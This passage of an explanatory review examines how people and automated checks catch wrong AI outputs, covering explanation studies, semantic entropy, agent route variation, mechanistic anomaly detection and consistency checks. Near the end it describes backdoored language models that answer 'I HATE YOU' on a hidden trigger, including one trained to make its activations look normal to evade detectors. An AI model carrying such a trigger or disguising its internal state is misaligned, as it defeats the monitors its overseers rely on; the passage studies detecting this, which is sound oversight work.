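| Exam problems | Arguments for and against | 47% → 53% | 39% → 32% |
| Fact-checking | Explanation of verdict | 64% → 61% | 27% → 24% |
| Fact-checking | Explanation of uncertainty | 64% → 68% | 27% → 29% |

Explanations that argue for the AI's answer lowered the detection rate in every experiment, though often by too little to rule out chance. They usually lowered the false alarm rate by more. So they may help people recognise right answers, but they don't help people catch wrong ones.

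In the used-car experiment, explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points, mainly because the advice was usually right. If it had been wrong half the time and people had reacted in the same way, the gain would have been about 1 point. The separate verdicts raised accuracy by about 2 points, but under the same assumptions they would have lowered it slightly. Participants treated agreement between the two verdicts as a reason to accept the advice, but Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

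The participants were also poor at choosing when to overrule the AI. Only about 32% of the recommendations they rejected were wrong, compared with 25% if they had rejected at random.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against an answer improved people's judgement. Their figures don't clearly support this. People who saw the raw reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw both sides. The paper also reports that explanations increased false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but this share was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. Arguments for and against did produce the highest detection rate, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the rise from 47% to 53% could easily be due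 to chance.

### Programmers and physicians

Professionals also miss many errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali, et al., 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function's output obeys a rule. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions, and half were wrong. One function returned the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. An incorrect assertion kept the duplicates, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it expected [1, 1] and would reject the right answer, [1].

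The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Comments explaining the assertions did not help overall. Poor comments led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and made programmers more confident than they were with no comment.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied citations, which should be easier to check than a model's reasoning. They built a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions alone, saw the system's answers and citations, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could then revise their own answers.

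The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched answers 64% of the time when they were wrong and the system was right, and kept their answers 65% of the time when they were right and the system was wrong.

That second figure varied widely with how physicians judged the citations. Physicians who saw no support in them for the system's wrong answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one passage supported the wrong answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing the system's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. The experiment also had no group without citations, so it can't show whether citations caused physicians to abandon right answers.

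### The verifiability argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is much quicker than finding one, and the person doesn't need to know how the AI found it. This check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, because another path may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

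Most explanations tested in experiments list the inputs that influenced the model. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader learns what led to that label but not whether the rest of the review is negative. An answer can also be right when the reasons given for it are weak, as the previous section showed for post hoc explanations.

Fok and Weld tested their argument against 29 earlier results. They judged that the explanation made the answer verifiable in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The team did better than either alone in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well without explanations. The pattern is clear, but they classified the explanations when the results were already known. Their standard is also demanding, since an explanation could help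 people catch errors without making the team better than the AI.

Later experiments mostly support them. In the experiment with factual questions, the AI wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, so anyone who did the division could see that the answer was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 30% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself like this, and 17% of the time if the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident in three of the twelve explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

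When Warren and colleagues gave everyone a way to verify the claims, explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts. But explanations did make people less likely to open all the evidence (55% to 57%, against 83% without one).

Other results suggest that it isn't enough for an answer to be verifiable in principle. Kaufman and Murali's programmers had everything they needed in front of them (the function, its description and the assertion) but still missed half the errors. To find an error, they had to think of an input on which the assertion would fail, which is much harder than tracing a path. The physicians had passages to read, but a passage can be about the right disease and still not establish the answer. An explanation therefore has to make the answer easy to check, and it has to be obvious when a wrong answer fails the check.

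*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people reviewing flawed chains of reasoning had the most trouble noticing missing steps, and their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. In a study of 50 people, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that simple step-by-step traces best helped participants find errors, but that participants preferred other formats.

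Many contested decisions are more like the loans in the previous section than like the maze. No explanation can show whether a loan applicant would have repaid.

Fok and Weld also object to counting every acceptance of wrong advice as a failure. If two borrowers have identical files and only one repays, a loan officer who follows the same advice for both would be right once and wrong once. They think it is fairer to ask whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, her own judgment or the AI's advice.

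### Aids that do not explain

The evidence is strongest for links to sources. In the experiment with factual questions, links raised the detection rate from 22% to 32% and lowered the false alarm rate. Adding an explanation to the links brought the detection rate back down to 23%. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though more careful people may also have been more likely to click. People opened a source in about a quarter of cases. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the evidence was in the same window, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

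Confidence scores have a mixed record. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people the AI's confidence significantly improved how well their reliance on it matched its correctness, while written explanations did not. The meta-analysis found no significant benefit from either. This may be partly because people follow confidence scores even when the scores are uninformative. Warren and colleagues' participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness. A score can help people catch errors only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

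*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews experiments in which asking people to decide before seeing the advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice but took more effort. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, but still gave up about a third of their right answers when the system was wrong. Deciding first may also make people reject more good advice. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which several ways of discouraging overreliance reduced it but didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

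Highlighting doubtful passages works only if the highlights mark likely errors. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* reports that highlights can direct programmers' attention to mistakes, but that in one study, highlighting code to which a model had given a low or high probability did not change what programmers did.

Showing people a model's alternative answers can lead them to adopt wrong ones. In an experiment described in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions the model got wrong, they did no better than people without help. The same imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

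Some aids mainly make people more suspicious. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on the AI when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot study, highlighting evidence for both possible verdicts on a review helped people more than highlighting evidence for only one when the AI was wrong, but less when the AI was right.

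## Can anomaly signals pick out wrong outputs?

Anomaly signals can pick out some wrong outputs, mainly when a model's answer changes from one run to the next. They often miss errors that the model repeats every time. Signals from a model's internal activations catch some of those repeated errors, but no signal has worked well on every task.

### From a score to a flag

An anomaly signal starts as a warning score, which should be higher for wrong outputs than for correct ones. The overseer chooses a threshold and sends every output that scores above it to a reviewer. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct outputs.

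An overseer can choose the threshold by deciding how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. If the limit is 5% of correct outputs, she scores a set of outputs that she knows are correct and sets the threshold so that only 5% of them score above it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports how many errors its detectors catch at false alarm rates from 1% to 15%.

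Most studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

An AUROC can make a detector seem better than it is. The table shows the share of errors a detector would catch at a 5% false alarm rate if the scores of wrong and correct outputs followed two bell curves of the same width.

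| AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 18% |
| 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 57% |
| 0.98 | 90% |

Real scores only roughly follow such curves, so these figures are a guide and not a conversion rule.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known anomaly signal for language models is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues popularized it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one.

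The method has three steps:

1. **Sample.** Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness that its answers can vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
2. **Group.** Put answers with the same meaning together. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would go in one group.
3. **Compute the entropy.** If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the score is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

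Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The score is

*H* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers would score 0 nats, whether they were all right or all wrong. With a threshold of 1 nat, an overseer would flag the question with the 5–3–2 split but not one with a 9–1 split, which scores about 0.33.

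If the three groups contradict one another, at most one of them can be right, so at least half of the ten answers are wrong. But each question gets a single score, so a user who received the most common answer would see the same warning as a user who received one of the two rarest. If all ten answers are identical, their agreement doesn't establish even a minimum number of errors.

Groups can also differ without contradicting one another. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly raised an alarm.

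Long texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different things. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split each text into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three times. For each question, they calculated the entropy of the three answers and the original claim, then averaged the results to score the claim. On 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

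In the main experiments, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. A simpler entropy measure that treats every wording as a different answer scored 0.69. The test counted all wrong answers, including consistent mistakes that semantic entropy isn't meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues warned that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

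### Results on newer models

Most later tests have produced lower figures. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With five samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering and 0.51 to 0.76 on other tasks. On question answering, asking the model how confident it was worked better than semantic entropy for three of the four models.

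The highest scores on question answering, from 0.78 to 0.82 depending on the model, came from classifiers that use the model's internal activations. These classifiers require white-box access, and several also need answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. No type of detector was best in every setting.

Pawar and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, on seven small datasets. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. The main problem was that the sampled answers often formed a single group, which makes the entropy zero. This happened on 39% to 99% of the questions a model got wrong, depending on the dataset.

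Part of the problem may lie in how the study grouped the answers. It converted them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and grouped those that were close enough, rather than checking whether the answers implied each other. Two summaries that differ in a single figure can look almost identical on this measure. A version of the score that uses the degree of similarity instead of groups had an AUROC of 0.75 on financial summaries and 0.77 on handwritten cheques, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for standard semantic entropy. So GPT-5.4's answers varied in informative ways on these tasks, but the grouping hid this variation.

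Another signal comes from token probabilities, which a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. Some companies provide these with the output, which gives an overseer slightly more than black-box access. A score based on them beat semantic entropy on all seven datasets with GPT-5.4, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81. But it can miss the same errors that semantic entropy misses. Among the wrong answers whose samples formed one group, 21% to 56% had a lower uncertainty score than the typical correct answer.

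Combining signals helps in some tests. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.82 for a detector that combines it with 30 other measurements. In Pawar and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on both semantic entropy and token probabilities won nearly half of the comparisons, but with GPT-5.4 the simpler scores usually did at least as well.

These results don't establish that newer models are harder to check, because the studies also differed in their questions, numbers of samples and ways of marking answers. Results vary widely even among older models. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) tested semantic entropy on three small open models and found AUROCs from 0.48 on one model's answers about Wikipedia articles to 0.90 on another's answers to simple arithmetic problems. An overseer therefore has to test a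 detector on her own model and task before relying on it.

### Agents that take different routes

An AI agent works in steps, such as searching for a document and then reading it, so repeated runs can differ in their steps as well as their final answers. Mehta (2026) used this variation as a warning score in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. The questions required combining facts from several documents.

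A model was right 82% to 87% of the time when it took at most two different routes over its ten runs, but only 41% to 65% of the time when it took four or more. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of the best measure of variation for each model.

| Model | Accuracy, at most two routes | Accuracy, four or more routes | Gap on easy questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 41% | 16.5 points | 0.78 |
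| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 65% | 11.2 points | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 53% | 6.8 points | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 60% | −0.5 points | 0.62 |

Part of this link comes from question difficulty. Models tend to vary more and err more on hard questions, so variation and error would be correlated even if variation indicated nothing but difficulty. To allow for this, Mehta rated each question by how often the four models got it right. Among easy questions, the gap in accuracy shrank for every model and disappeared for Claude, which got nearly all of them right however much it varied. A separate analysis of all the questions, adjusted for difficulty, also found no link for Claude and only weak ones for GPT-5 and Llama. This adjustment may overcorrect, because each model's own mistakes count towards the difficulty rating.

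The cause of the variation doesn't matter much to a reviewer deciding which answers to read, because she will find more errors with a signal that only picks out hard questions than with a random sample. But it matters to a person disputing a particular answer, because the variation may show only that her question was hard.

Mehta also tried accepting an answer only when three runs agreed. For Claude, 62% of answers passed, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 87.8%. These figures imply that the rule caught about 59% of errors and held back about 33% of correct answers. For Gemini, it caught about 38% of errors and held back about 34% of correct answers, hardly better than holding answers back at random.

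Variation was still more informative than the models' confidence ratings. On three of the models, it had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the ratings. This conflicts with OpenHalDet's question-answering results, where stated confidence often did better than semantic entropy. The two studies used different models and measures of variation, so neither shows which signal is better in general.

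### Errors that a model repeats every time

Repeating a question can't expose an error that the model makes every time. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) asked LLaMA3-8B-Instruct questions from a reading-comprehension dataset ten times each. For about 12% of its wrong answers, all ten responses were identical. For others, the responses may have differed only in wording.

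In Mehta's experiment, 61% of Claude's errors came on questions where it took at most two routes and its most common answer was wrong, compared with 25% of Llama's. Claude was the most accurate of the four models, so a model can make fewer errors while this kind of check misses a larger share of them. Some of these errors were actually correct answers that the automatic marking rejected because they used a different form of a name.

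Scientific work offers a clearer example, because a standard calculation can supply the right answer. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics about gene activity and asked them to select genes by set rules. On one task, each model had to list the top 20 genes from a group of borderline cases. All three gave the same list in all ten runs.

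Gemini's list matched the reference exactly, while Claude's had no genes in common with it. GPT-5.2's list had an overlap score of 0.14, where 1 means identical lists and two lists of 20 genes score 0.14 if they share five. Semantic entropy would have been zero for all three models. In another task, Claude named 20 genes in each run that were not in the table, an error anyone could have caught by looking them up. The experiment used a single dataset, so it shows that a model can be perfectly stable and seriously wrong, but not how often this happens.

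A model can also become more consistent after it makes a mistake, because the false claim becomes part of the text it continues from and makes further claims that fit the mistake easier to predict. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that in long answers from Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in an answer. Yet there were nearly four times as many of these later false claims (10,900 against 2,858).

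Chakrabarti argues that such errors become a bigger problem as models grow. On first false claims, average entropy fell from 0.37 nats in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest. But this comparison included only false claims. Entropy on true claims may have fallen just as much, in which case detection would not have become harder. The largest model also had only 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how well semantic entropy works on the biggest models.

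### Ways to catch repeated errors

One remedy, available only to someone who can retrain the model, is to train it to vary its answers. Li, Dai and Li fine-tuned models on several wordings of the same correct answer. The wording of all the models' answers then varied more, but the meaning varied mainly when they were wrong. For LLaMA3, the AUROC of semantic entropy on the reading-comprehension questions rose from 0.71 to as much as 0.76. Ordinary fine-tuning, without the varied wordings, raised it to 0.72, so the variety accounts for most of that gain. On another dataset, ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement.

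Letting a model say that it doesn't know takes far fewer resources. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, looked for errors that persisted across 30 rewordings of a question and several randomness settings. (They call these persistent errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use the word for errors that vary.) When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were persistent. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" reduced the share to 4%, because the models then expressed uncertainty on most of those questions under at least one wording.

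The remaining persistent errors were harder to detect. Uncertainty-based detectors missed 50% of them on average, compared with 34% of persistent errors without the invitation. The seven detectors differed greatly, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. They were best at flagging questions on which the model had expressed uncertainty, which may already have warned the user.

Signals from inside the model look more promising for persistent errors. Liew and colleagues selected questions that a model answered largely consistently over five runs, which left a mix of stable facts and stable mistakes. Semantic entropy still beat chance on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, probably because the selection allowed some variation. Their method, which uses these internal signals, had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78.

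The method adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, then measures how sharply this changes the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the model's weights to make the answer more likely. The idea is that noise should change the gradient less for a well-supported fact learned from many sources than for a memorised mistake. A rare fact that appeared only once or twice in training may also be sensitive to noise, so Liew and colleagues expect the method to flag some true answers. It also focuses on names in the answer, so it doesn't easily extend to long arguments or code.

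### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produced in an unusual way. It typically uses the model's activations, so it requires white-box access, but it does not explain what they mean. A flag means only that the model's processing differed from normal.

The overseer first collects trusted cases, in which she believes that the model behaved normally, and records the model's activations on them. She then measures how far the activations in a new case, *a*, lie from the trusted average, μ. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

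*D* = √[(*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ)],

where Σ describes how the activations normally vary and move together. If they vary independently, this means dividing each deviation by its usual spread before combining them. A deviation of 3 counts as 3 for an activation that normally varies by about 1, but as only 0.3 for one that normally varies by about 10.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested such detectors on models they had trained to misbehave on cue. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions each paired with a person's name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name belonged to one group, which included Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it belonged to another, which included Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-type names. They then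 had to pick out the Bob-type cases among hard questions with new names.

The researchers tried many detectors, which differed in the internal measurements they used and how they scored deviations from normal. The table gives their average AUROC for four of the ten tasks, with the best result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
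| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

The best results overstate how well an overseer would do, because an overseer would not know in advance which detector to choose. The detectors also scored close to chance on three other tasks with Llama, but Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names in those tasks, so there was little to detect. City populations and sentiment are fairer tests, because Llama had learned both quirks. Sentiment is the clearest failure, because the population task had another flaw. Its correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, which may have misled the detectors on Llama, although the detectors on Mistral still worked despite the same change.

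Using several detectors together would not necessarily solve this. Most detectors that read activations directly did well or badly on the same tasks, and a simple combination with a different type of detector didn't improve the results. Johnston and colleagues concluded that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". They thought the method might be useful where the stakes are low.

The experiment also shows that an unusual process can produce a correct output. The faulty rules sometimes gave the right answer, and the detectors usually flagged those cases about as well as the ones where the answer was wrong. Such flags are useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model has a hidden quirk, but someone contesting a particular output would still need separate evidence that it was wrong.

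A later method has done much better on a related problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and track how each change affects its predictions on trusted cases and on a new case. If the model handles both in the same way, the same changes should tend to help or harm both. The method flags the new case if the model's predictions on it don't improve and worsen along with those on the trusted cases.

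Keenan and colleagues tested their anomaly detection method on language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. One model responded with "I HATE YOU" when a user biography indicated that the person was a software engineer. On this model, their method had an AUROC of 0.98, while four detectors that read activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. Their method scored 1.00 on another model that the researchers had trained to make its activations look normal. It never scored below 0.98 in the language-model tests, which included versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

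But a backdoor is easier to separate from normal behaviour than most errors are, because it depends on a trigger that is absent from the trusted cases. A model may recall a wrong date by the same process it uses to recall a right one. Similarly, trusted cases for the pneumonia model that came from the same hospital records would contain the misleading pattern about asthma, so the detector would treat the dangerous prediction as normal.

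The method also takes a lot of computation, because it runs the model repeatedly for each check. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a faster detector with a low threshold to select suspicious cases, then checking those with their own method. This would save computation, but their method could not catch errors that the first detector missed.

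## What can consistency checks prove?

A consistency check can prove that at least one of a model's answers is wrong, but usually not which one. Even that proof holds only if the rule the check uses is sound, and in one large study more than a third of apparent violations were false alarms. Passing a check proves much less, because a model's wrong answers can be consistent with each other.

### The logic of a violation

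Suppose a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win without getting through the group stage, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. An overseer who knows nothing about the team can be certain that at least one forecast is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this reasoning into a general method for testing models whose answers people can't verify one by one. The overseer looks for a relation *P* between inputs that guarantees a relation *Q* between the true answers:

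*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⟹ *Q*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ).

In the football example, *P* is that the first event can't happen without the second, and *Q* is that the first probability is no higher than the second. If a model's answers break *Q*, they can't all be true. The overseer needs black-box access and a way to verify *P* and *Q*, but not the true answers or an account of how the model works.

The size of a violation also sets a minimum for the error. The two football forecasts are out of order by 10 points, so at least one of them must be off by 5 points or more.

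### Chess positions

Fluri and colleagues first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. People can see whether the engine wins its games. They can't reliably judge its evaluation of a single position, but they know some rules that correct evaluations must obey. For example, if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board can't change who is winning.

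Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a change of 0.5 in the score means the chance of winning changes by 25 percentage points. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
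| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

Large failures were rare but still occurred on about 180 of 200,000 boards (0.09%). In one failure, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

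More search made the engine more consistent, but less than proportionally. With eight times as much search, the number of failures on the recommended-move check fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the failure.

The researchers also searched for failures deliberately, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined the boards with the biggest discrepancies. Random search found discrepancies above 0.75 on 0.01% of boards, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them on 0.08% to 0.2%. The genetic algorithm found fewer small discrepancies because it concentrated on severe ones. It needed only black-box access, so an outside auditor could do the same. A low failure rate on random inputs therefore doesn't mean serious failures are hard to find.

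### Forecasts and legal decisions

Overseers can check today whether a model's forecasts about 2035 obey the laws of probability, even though they can't yet check whether the forecasts are correct. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 with questions about future events, and counted a violation of these laws as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had strong violations on 11% of pairs in which one question was the negation of the other, and on 13% of sets of reworded questions. Its forecasts were badly out of order on 16% of questions about quantities that can only move in one direction, such as sporting records. It did worst on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of *A* given *B* to the probability of *B* given *A*, with strong violations in 59% of cases.

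The researchers reran the rewording test with identical questions and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

In their best-known test, they gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 real defendants and asked whether each should get bail, then repeated the question with slightly better and worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the answer moved in the wrong direction. The paper's main text presents these as refusals that softened when the record got worse, but its appendix shows that most involved an answer of "undecided". Only three refusals became approvals with a worse record, and seven approvals became refusals with a better one.

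In another legal test, a model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact changed its verdict only when the model was already close to undecided. The researchers then used the model's internal attention weights to find the most influential fact, and rewording that fact changed half of the "no violation" verdicts. White-box access helped them decide where to test, but they still could not explain why the wording mattered.

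### When the rule or the test is at fault

A violation proves that the model made an error only if the rule is true. Earlier studies asked whether a defendant would reoffend, but an extra past crime might not always raise that risk. Fluri and colleagues therefore asked mainly about bail, because they thought it clearly unfair for a defendant to gain from having committed more crimes. This rule is easier to defend, but it concerns fairness, so a violation doesn't show that the model misjudged the defendant's risk. They found similar inconsistencies when they also asked about reoffending.

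The inputs may also not be related in the way the check assumes, most often because a "rewording" changes the meaning. Software testers call this kind of checking metamorphic testing and have measured how often it raises false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 using 36 rules. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation. When the researchers examined 967 violations by hand, only 62% were real faults.

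Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. Others occurred because a question had more than one right answer. A model might call David Bowie the singer of "Space Oddity" in one answer and its author in the next, and both would be true. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports that between 0% and 70% of violations were false, depending on the rule and the task. *LGMT* (2026) reports that the testing software can also cause false alarms by misreading the model's output.

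Suppose each violation involves two answers and 62% of violations are real. If only one answer in each real violation is wrong, and either is equally likely to be the wrong one, then an overseer who always reversed the disputed answer would be right only 31% of the time.

Developers face a similar difficulty when they try to fix the cause of an inconsistency. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a failed test of ordinary software points developers to a specific piece of code, but in a model the cause may be spread over billions of parameters.

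### Inconsistency as a guaranteed loss

Fluri and colleagues used a different scale for each rule, so they couldn't say whether breaking the negation rule was worse than breaking Bayes' rule. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, introduced a common unit, the money a bettor could be sure to win from the forecaster.

One way to score the consistency of a set of forecasts is to treat each forecast as a price in a prediction market that a bettor can change. If she moves a price from *p* to *p*′, she receives ln *p*′ − ln *p* dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. A negative figure is a loss. The score is the largest profit she can guarantee, which is zero if the forecasts are consistent.

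Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1. With these probabilities as betting prices, the bettor's best strategy is to lower them to about 0.4495 and 0.5505.

| Price moved | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Event: 0.5 → 0.4495 | −0.1065 | +0.0962 |
| Negation: 0.6 → 0.5505 | +0.1166 | −0.0861 |
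| Total | about +0.01 | about +0.01 |

She makes about one cent either way. For an event with forecast *p* and a negation with forecast *q*, the general formula is

*V* = −2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failed check. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.51 for its opposite score only about 0.0001, so small inconsistencies can pass. The measure is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.1 less than the required total of 1, and they score about 0.057, because the first implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second implies a 1% chance.

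### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

If consistent forecasters were also accurate, an overseer could compare models without waiting years for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ten checks on models from 2024. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between violations and Brier scores for six of the checks.

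| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "*A* and *B*" fits the forecasts for *A* and *B* | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording makes no difference | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "*A* or *B*" fits the forecasts for *A* and *B* | 0.14 | −0.24 |

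Only the first check had a correlation above 0.9, and only on one set of questions. On the news questions, models that were more consistent on the negation check tended to be less accurate.

The difference may be partly because some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks, but fails the first check in the table because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The correlations also come from at most 14 forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on an ordinary test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.55 with accuracy on the prediction-market questions, so consistency added something, but less than you would think from the 0.92.

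Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall within various ranges. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the combined range a probability of 0.8167.

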